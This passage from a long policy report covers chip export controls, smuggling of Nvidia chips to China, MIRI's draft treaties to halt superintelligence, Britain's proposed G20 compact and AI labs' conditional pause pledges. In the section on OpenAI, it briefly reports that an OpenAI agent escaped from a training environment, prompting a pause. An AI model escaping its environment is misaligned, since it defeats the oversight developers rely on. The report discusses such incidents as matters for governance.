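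From early 2024, other members wrote the blocked items into their own laws. France acted in February, and Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had followed by September. Fortnam (2024) reported in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners* that the US rule also rewarded countries with comparable controls by giving them an exception from licensing. Eleven countries qualified at the start, though not for every technology.

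Separate national lists left gaps, especially inside the European Union, where a company could move goods from a country that controlled them to one that didn't, and export them from there. In 2025 the European Commission added the blocked items to the EU's own list. The Dutch industry network Holland High Tech, citing the *Financial Times*, says this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

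Russia could veto only changes to the shared Wassenaar lists, because each government had kept the power to license its own exports. The other members could still impose the controls, but more slowly and less uniformly. They have not founded a new group without Russia, partly because many national laws refer to the Wassenaar lists. According to CSIS, European governments also feared that a new group would look like a move against China.

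### Control over a few suppliers

Few companies can make the chips that train the most capable models. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. A government that can direct these firms can restrict chip sales without policing every possible buyer.

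Washington could direct only some suppliers of chipmaking equipment, so in 2023 it sought support from the Netherlands and Japan, according to Mondaq's *The UK Continues to Expand Its Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which use an older technology than extreme ultraviolet.

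Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims power over goods made abroad with its technology. Each rule has two parts (Holland & Knight, 2024). One defines the products covered, usually by the US software or equipment used to make them, and the other names the destination or customer. Suppose a listed Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American tools. If the chip meets both parts of the rule, the factory needs a US licence, even though neither company is American. The injunction that stopped Argentina's payments worked in a similar way, by binding the firms that carried them.

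In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extended US control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Bureau also added 140 companies and institutions to its list of restricted customers. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The exemption gave other supplier countries a reason to adopt matching rules, since Washington might otherwise regulate their exporters directly. The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security concerns, so it is hard to say how much of their cooperation came from American pressure.

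### Four years of changing rules

The original controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country, a requirement the Bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

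In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models. Destinations that accepted security conditions would have received American chips and models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

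China also had leverage. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put off a rule extending export controls to affiliates of restricted companies. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China postponed new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its US volume, an independent American laboratory had to test shipments, and the buyer had to screen its customers.

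Ten months later the Bureau tightened the rules on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change, which took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At full speed, they could perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days.

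The rule adds together data centres that operate as one network. This makes it harder to rent a large cluster for training, but a company could still run finished models on many small, separate blocks of chips. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training home and keep running models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-owned customers. The Commerce Secretary judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). None of the five had refused to join an agreement, but their data centres now bear part of the cost of restraining China. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

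The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Commerce Department has restricted models by other, less precise means. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by disabling them for every customer, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

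### Licensed, stored and smuggled chips

On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast released licensing figures for Nvidia and AMD chips. The totals in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) count approvals rather than deliveries. Many of the approved chips never reached mainland China because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them.

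Other chips arrived without licences. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to a million chips.

| Chips for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the US government | More than 879,000 |
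| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| H200s obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |
| Restricted chips already in China, converted from SemiAnalysis's estimate | 750,000 to 1 million |

The last row depends on one firm's data and a rough conversion. Even half that figure would probably exceed the number of licensed H200s that have entered the mainland.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made $12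 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Mast's committee also says that Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. A limit on compute would need a way to track chips after sale, because intermediaries can resell them.

### China's own chips and models

Chinese manufacturers have replaced some of what the controls withhold. Within a year of the first controls, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Muhammad Amir concludes that "capability migrated rather than disappeared". The phone chip is weak evidence for this, because AI processors are much larger and a factory that can make phone chips may still struggle to produce AI processors in large numbers. The phone also went on sale a few days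 before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, so it is poor evidence of the combined controls' effect.

More recent evidence supports Amir, though. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time Beijing began admitting H200s. Beijing would have little reason to turn away American chips if it thought its own industry could never catch up. Reuters found that demand for computing power in China was still growing, so Beijing may also be accepting a shortage now to become independent later.

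The best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones at the end of 2026. Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because US labs keep their strongest systems in-house. But the gap is a poor measure of the controls' effect. Chinese labs can work around a chip shortage with better software, smuggled hardware or rented machines, and nobody can observe how advanced their models would be with unrestricted access to chips.

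### A reason to join or a reason to refuse

Supporters of controls can argue that chips are a good inducement because members could sell them only to states that accept a common limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full access to foreign chips is worth 10 a year to an outside state and that obeying the limit reduces that benefit by 4. If the state's own factories and smugglers already supply a share *s* of the chips it wants, it gets 6 by joining and 10*s* by staying out, so it joins only if *s* is below 60%.

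The inducement weakens as substitutes improve. If *s* starts at 30% and rises by 10 points a year, the inducement lasts three years. If the controls lead the outsider to build factories faster, so that *s* rises by 15 points a year, it lasts two. The offer must also be conditional on joining. An outsider that can buy the chips without joining gets 10, and one that expects to be refused even after joining would give up 4 and gain nothing.

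US policy has met neither condition. The January 2026 terms for the H200 protected American supply and security but did not limit what a Chinese buyer could train. The Bureau also justified its policy in that document by the need to maintain US "technological superiority", which gives Beijing little reason to think that accepting a limit would bring equal access. The AI Diffusion Rule did tie chips to conditions, but nobody enforced it, so the offer was never tested. The licence exception of 2024 rewarded countries that had mostly adopted matching controls already. The argument that controls could bring China into an agreement therefore remains untested. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s doesn't settle the question, because Beijing might find an offer of Nvidia's newest chips harder to refuse.

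Critics think the controls have already made an agreement less likely. China has complained at the United Nations that such controls obstruct peaceful uses of technology, and SIPRI records a call there for an alternative approach to multilateral trade controls. Amir asks whether Beijing would pause "while American firms held a lead". He would settle for limits that benefit each state whatever its rivals do, such as keeping a human in charge of lethal force and setting up crisis channels between governments. He also argues that AI, unlike a nuclear programme, has no central facility to inspect. He gives too little weight to how few companies can make the chips, though his argument becomes more accurate as China builds its own supply.

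By preserving the American lead in AI, export controls could make Washington more willing to sign a limit and Beijing less willing. Washington's fear of losing first place to China would grow if Chinese labs drew level. The net effect may depend on whether Washington offers to relax the controls in return for a limit, which it had not done by December 2026.

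## Draft treaties to halt superintelligence and their voting rules

If Washington and Beijing agreed to trade access to chips for a common limit on AI, their negotiators could start from two published drafts. Both come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the book draft") is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the two-power draft") in November 2025. Its council would start with only the United States and China.

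The two texts share most of their rules. Both ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. The two-power draft describes limits on models' abilities as preferable, but it limits compute because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of one unmonitored cluster could hardly train a banned model in secret. Both drafts also ban research that would make AI more capable for the same amount of compute.

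### Who decides

Under the book draft, every party has one vote in a yearly conference, which elects ten members of a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, without the veto they have at the UN. Most decisions need a simple majority, so eight members could outvote the United States and China together. Two-thirds of the council must attend, and six votes are enough when only ten members do.

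In the two-power draft, the United States and China must agree on everything the council does, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. They can invite other governments to join their discussions, but not to vote. The draft's case for this design is that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that no agreement would work without both countries.

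| Decision | Book draft | Two-power draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the training limit for 30 days | Director-general alone | Director-general alone |
| Keep the lower limit after that | Majority of council members voting | United States and China |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority of the council | United States and China |
| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
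| Change the treaty's text | All parties, with no objection | United States and China |
| Leave | Any party, after 12 months' notice and giving up its chip clusters | The same |

The two-power draft also gives Washington and Beijing control over other countries' ordinary projects. A French laboratory that wanted to use 10^23 operations to train a language model for schools would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre, either of whom could refuse.

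### Lowering the 10^24 limit

The two-power draft estimates that better software has historically cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 operations after one year and 1.2 × 10^22 after four to keep its effect constant. The four-year limit would be just above the level at which monitoring starts. The draft's research ban is meant to slow this trend, but the draft expects that some progress may be impossible to stop.

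Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for the same result by a factor of 7.2. A second jump of that size would let a training run at the legal limit match one that previously needed 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

Under both drafts, the director-general, who heads the treaty's technical staff, could respond to such a jump by lowering the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The same emergency power covers the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. Any change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

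In the book draft, the council has 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes, and a majority of those present and voting decides. The result binds every party, including any that voted no. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, but with a lower threshold and far fewer voters.

The same rule could also loosen the limit. Exempting an activity, such as training self-driving cars, takes two-thirds of the council, or ten votes if everyone attends. Raising the limit for everybody seems to take only a majority, because the draft treats it as an ordinary technical change. A government could argue that a very large increase altered the article's purpose and so needed a formal amendment, but the draft doesn't specify who would decide. Requiring two-thirds to raise the limit and a simple majority to lower it would have protected the treaty's aim better.

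Under the two-power draft, either power can end an emergency cut by withholding its approval on day 30. Nothing in the text stops the director-general from issuing a new 30-day order the next day, and recalling the director-general requires both powers. But each power may veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft doesn't specify whether that veto applies during the first 30 days. If it does, emergency orders would work against every country except the two with the largest AI industries.

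If the two powers each have an independent 90% chance (an invented figure) of accepting a yearly cut, the chance that both accept four cuts in a row is about 43%. If each of the book draft's 15 council members had the same independent 90% chance of accepting a cut, all four cuts would almost certainly pass. Real governments influence one another's votes, so the gap would probably be smaller, but it would still be large.

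The stated purpose of the consensus rule is to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The rule does let any member veto an increase. But an unchanged limit becomes looser in effect as software improves, and any member can also veto lowering it to compensate.

### Changing the treaty's text

The book draft has much stricter rules for amending its main articles. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and a single objection defeats it. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. This avoids the long wait for ratifications that has slowed the Montreal Protocol's amendments, but one determined opponent can still block an amendment. If each of 190 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, an amendment would pass about 15% of the time.

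The rule therefore gives every government a veto over changes to the treaty's articles, but almost none over changes to its numbers and other technical details. This may be sensible, because a state can judge the articles before it joins and only the technical details can change against its will. But those details include the boundaries of banned research, which matter a great deal to any country with a software industry.

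In the two-power draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. The council must send the other parties the proposal and its reasons, but need not adopt their suggestions. Two governments could thus rewrite the obligations of all the others. According to the draft's commentary, revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require this.

The council can also admit new members, and the paper suggests it might choose states with special leverage over AI development. Each new member would get a veto. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given change, two members will both accept it 81% of the time, and five will all accept it 59% of the time. Washington and Beijing would therefore have good reason to keep the council small, as the paper also recommends.

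### Joining and leaving

The book draft has no article on entry into force, though it counts several deadlines from the date the treaty takes effect, including 120 days for moving chip clusters into declared facilities. Under the Vienna Convention's default, the treaty would then take effect only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. If 100 governments negotiated the text, any of them could hold it up, which is worse than the test-ban treaty's requirement of 44 ratifications. The two-power design avoids most of this danger if only the United States and China negotiate it and the others join later.

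It also describes a gradual start as one possible path. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would adopt the ban only after testing the verification methods. A refusal at an early stage would do the others little harm, since nobody would yet have given up much.

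Under either draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and decide that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, wording that comes from nuclear treaties. During the notice period, it must send all its monitored chip clusters to approved control abroad or make them permanently unusable. It must do the same with its equipment for making advanced chips, which the drafts define as those at 28 nanometres or finer. That definition covers the processors in phones and laptops, so a country such as South Korea would have to give up most of its modern chip industry to leave. This disposal requirement does not come from nuclear treaties, and the two-power draft reports finding nothing comparable in earlier withdrawal clauses.

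The condition is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear facilities intact. A state that had surrendered its chips would need years to rebuild. But a government determined to leave could keep its chips, and the paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea. It also mentions stronger methods left out of the draft treaty, such as switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

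The condition may also discourage governments from joining. In the two-power draft, a country without a council seat has no vote and can escape a decision it dislikes only by losing its AI hardware. That might not deter a government with few chips, but it would probably deter Japan or India unless staying out were worse.

### Non-parties, from denied chips to force

Both drafts try to make staying out worse than joining. Article I reserves AI chips and the means of making them to parties. The book draft's trade rules presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to outsiders. Equipment for making AI chips gets no presumption of approval even between parties, because the agency must first judge whether the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. Outsiders can get ordinary advanced chips only with the agency's permission, so they could run short of parts for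 phones and cars as well as data centres.

Many chips still leak through the US export controls, which a few suppliers apply without China's cooperation. If China joined the agreement, no large alternative supplier would remain, so the threat to cut off chips would be considerably stronger.

Taiwan's chip factories are an awkward case because many governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. The two-power draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

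If denial fails, Article XII of both drafts permits force. A party that has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

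Both drafts let one party attack on its own judgment, without a prior vote, so the most dangerous decision in either text has the lowest voting threshold. The council reviews the attack afterwards. In the book draft, a majority could then reprimand the attacker. In the two-power draft, both the United States and China would have to agree to a reprimand, so neither could be censured without its own consent.

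The trigger for an attack is also broader than it looks, because both drafts presume that any unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a non-party that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, about as many as OpenAI used for an open model it released in 2025. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the party considering it would be the first to judge whether it was.

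### Legal and strategic objections

The main legal difficulty is that the parties can promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, but that promise can't bind a country that never joined the treaty. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require acting first. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have argued for decades about how far it permits earlier action. A training run is very different from the usual examples in that debate, such as an army massing at the border.

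A treaty that authorises pre-emptive strikes on data centres could be void if those strikes amount to aggression. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot agree to depart, and the ban on aggression is a standard example. A ruling that the strikes are aggression could therefore threaten the whole agreement, including its limits on training. Negotiators could avoid this by leaving the use of force out of the text.

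The two-power draft responds that similar agreements leave the threat implicit, and that spelling it out strengthens deterrence and lets the parties write in restraints. It cites the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes act this way, but they don't establish that the law allows it. The draft also cautions that precedent shows a measure is feasible without showing that it will work.

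A threat to bomb a data centre is believable against a small state but much less so against a country with nuclear weapons. Both founding members of the council have nuclear weapons, so the drafts are weakest against the two governments whose departure would do the most damage.

A more practical objection is that the chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If everyone had dismantled their chips and factories, that country might need a decade or more. The authors concede this and call their choice a compromise that keeps existing AI services running. They are optimistic that inspection and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

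They also respond to the objection that monitoring chips and tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that the current path might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair criticism of the current path, but it doesn't address the power their draft gives two governments, one of them a one-party state, to change the rules for everyone else.

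The authors want worldwide enforcement because they expect a narrower halt to be short-lived. They estimate that an American halt alone would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. On those figures, the first holdouts that matter are the two council members, the United States and China, and other countries matter only once both have agreed. In 2025 the authors did not think either government was worried enough to sign. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, but a voting rule cannot persuade them of it.

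### When the limits should end

Both drafts are of unlimited duration. The two-power draft suggests lifting the limits after researchers have built a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and agree that their methods work, but it leaves the details open. In July 2026, Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties for precedents and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty.

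Finke proposes a five-year limit. During that time a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing it, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. The parties would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Under MIRI's drafts the limits stay until someone changes them, so a government that wants to keep restraining AI can block their removal. Finke's plan favors a government that wants to resume development, because the limits lapse unless the parties act and it need only refuse to extend them. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen subset of signatories could approve the move to the next phase, but a subset that excluded both the United States and China could approve conditions that neither would respect.

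The obvious conditions for relaxing a limit each have a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Accident counts are weak evidence because a low count under a limit shows little about what would happen without one, and anyone who wanted the limit to continue could cause accidents. Finke settles on a date combined with later conditions because states could accept a date now, while nobody can yet specify the right conditions.

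The notice period for leaving, four months, is also much shorter than in MIRI's drafts. Finke imagines a non-signatory that suddenly obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories should be able to resume in time to stay ahead.

Suppose an outsider needs four months to build and three to train, and the signatories detect the project halfway through construction and immediately give notice of withdrawal. They would be free of the treaty in month six if the notice period is four months, a month before the outsider finishes, but not until month fourteen if it is twelve. The longer period gives the remaining members time to remove a departing state's chips, but it also leaves all of them exposed to an outsider.

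A short notice period is open to abuse because the departing state decides for itself what counts as an extraordinary event. A member that only wanted to get ahead could use the clause and give its rivals four months' warning. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The case for easy exit therefore depends on how well the agreement deals with non-parties, and strong chip controls would weaken that case.

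### Britain's compact and the role of middle powers

Under the book draft, Britain would have a designated council seat because it is a permanent member of the Security Council, while Canada, Japan and Brazil would compete for the ten elected seats. The ten elected members could together decide any majority vote. Under the two-power draft, none of these countries would have a vote unless both founders, the United States and China, agreed to admit it.

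The British government is trying a looser approach. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must always remain in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four "guardrails":

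- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of the four points limits compute or bans the release of a model, and the statement includes no voting rule or penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may make the guardrails more specific. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister called the four points "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" and said the independent experts might work inside the labs. He also said some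 people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can block any sentence in a declaration, and its declarations aren't legally binding. The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, and was careful to credit President Trump with the word "guardrails". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

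Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Such a coalition could go ahead without a reluctant government, as the Wassenaar members did when Russia blocked their shared list. Its members could require independent checks on any model sold in their countries, and American companies that wanted those customers would have to accept them. But a company could delay its release there, and the checks would not cover models it used only internally. The coalition would find it harder still to limit training, because most of the largest training runs take place in the United States and China, which might not join.

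## AI companies' conditional pledges and antitrust law

Britain's coalition could hardly limit the training runs of American companies, but some of those companies have offered to slow down. Their most far-reaching offers depend on rivals doing the same.

| Who and when | Promise or action | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | To pause training | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic |
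| Anthropic, June 2026 | "Expects" it would slow or pause | Other developers near the frontier verifiably do so | Systems that nobody has built yet |
| Staff of the leading labs, July 2026 | None; they asked the US government for help | – | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | To admit outside evaluators | None | The evaluators |
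| Anthropic, November 2026 | To delay its next model and wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | None | Anthropic and the evaluators it admits |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Proposed shared limits on capability | Labs agree on them | Nobody named |

### From pausing alone to pausing together

In a 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping while rivals went ahead would not make the world safer. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

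The conditional pledge followed in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require a way to check that labs around the world had stopped. Favaro and Clark think such a system will be hard to build, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. A single lab could stop immediately, but they think this would mainly change who was in front.

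Critics doubted the offer. Outlook Business quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to use because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the company wanted the government "to save us from... you". The pledge requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody can verify a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do then. A better test is whether Anthropic helps build the verification systems, as it promised in the same essay.

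The July staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier", assigned that job to governments. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan reported, although the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than pause immediately.

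### What OpenAI and Anthropic did without waiting

OpenAI's own safety policy already commits it to stop development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that its agents' escape in July may have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month. In September, the company paused its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It evidently accepted some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, but it alone decided when to stop and on what conditions to resume.

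That month Altman told his staff at a meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree (Bloomberg, cited in Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Asked why he did not sit down with the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind to make a plan, Altman replied, "I think that will happen." The companies signed the White House Accord later in September, but its commitments are voluntary and include no common limit on capability.

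Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Labs would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their offices and systems. Democratic governments and the industry would then work together to govern the pace of development, while the United States sought an understanding with China and kept its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

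Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists what they would monitor, including how much AI research the company's models perform and how it divides its compute. A rival would need this kind of information to know whether Anthropic had slowed down.

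By November, Amodei was offering delays as well as access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Meanwhile, it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

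Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the voluntary 14-day delay. Parekh (2026) takes this comparison from Reuters in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The gap roughly indicates how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. Favaro and Clark report that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 8% in 14 days and by 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to mind the voluntary delays.

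### A veto for every rival

If every lab promises to slow down once all the others do, any one of them can prevent the slowdown by refusing to join. Anthropic's condition includes verification, so a rival could also block the pause without openly refusing, by keeping inspectors out. The rival might be a Chinese company, because Favaro and Clark want labs in several countries to stop together.

The condition protects the labs that accept it, because none has to stop while a competitor continues. It also keeps labs from profiting from others' restraint, as the highest entry threshold does in the earlier example of ten identical states. It fails when one lab prefers racing to a joint pause. A lab that is behind might fear that a pause would lock in the current ranking, and another might think the danger is small.

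Another weakness of conditional promises is that everyone can keep them without slowing down. If lab A promises to slow when lab B does, and B promises the same, both can race without breaking their word. China and the United States have been in a similar position over the test-ban treaty for years. A common starting date would help, but the labs would have to agree on one.

A lab could instead promise to slow down once companies with a given share of frontier compute had made the same promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of that compute, and that each independently has an 80% chance of joining.

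| Condition | Who can block it alone | Chance that it takes effect | Most compute that could stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five join | Any of the five | 33% | None |
| Companies with at least 75% join | Only the largest | 68% | 25% |
| Companies with at least two-thirds join | Nobody | 78% | 30% |

Real companies watch one another, so their choices would not be independent, but a lower threshold would still make the pledge easier to trigger. However, an outsider with up to 30% of the compute may keep going, and it could overtake the members if they stopped completely. The threshold suits a modest slowdown better than a complete stop, because the members could slow down a little and stay ahead.

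The members could also fall below the threshold after the pledge takes effect. Suppose companies with exactly 75% of the compute join and stop adding to it, while the outsider increases its own by 40%. The members' share falls to 68%, and their obligation lapses unless the pledge counts only the shares held on the day it starts. Somebody would also have to measure those shares. Smuggled and rented chips make the Chinese figures especially uncertain, and a company that wanted to block the pause would have a reason to dispute the count.

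### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's November proposal uses capability limits rather than a share of compute. Altman and Brockman wrote that labs should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

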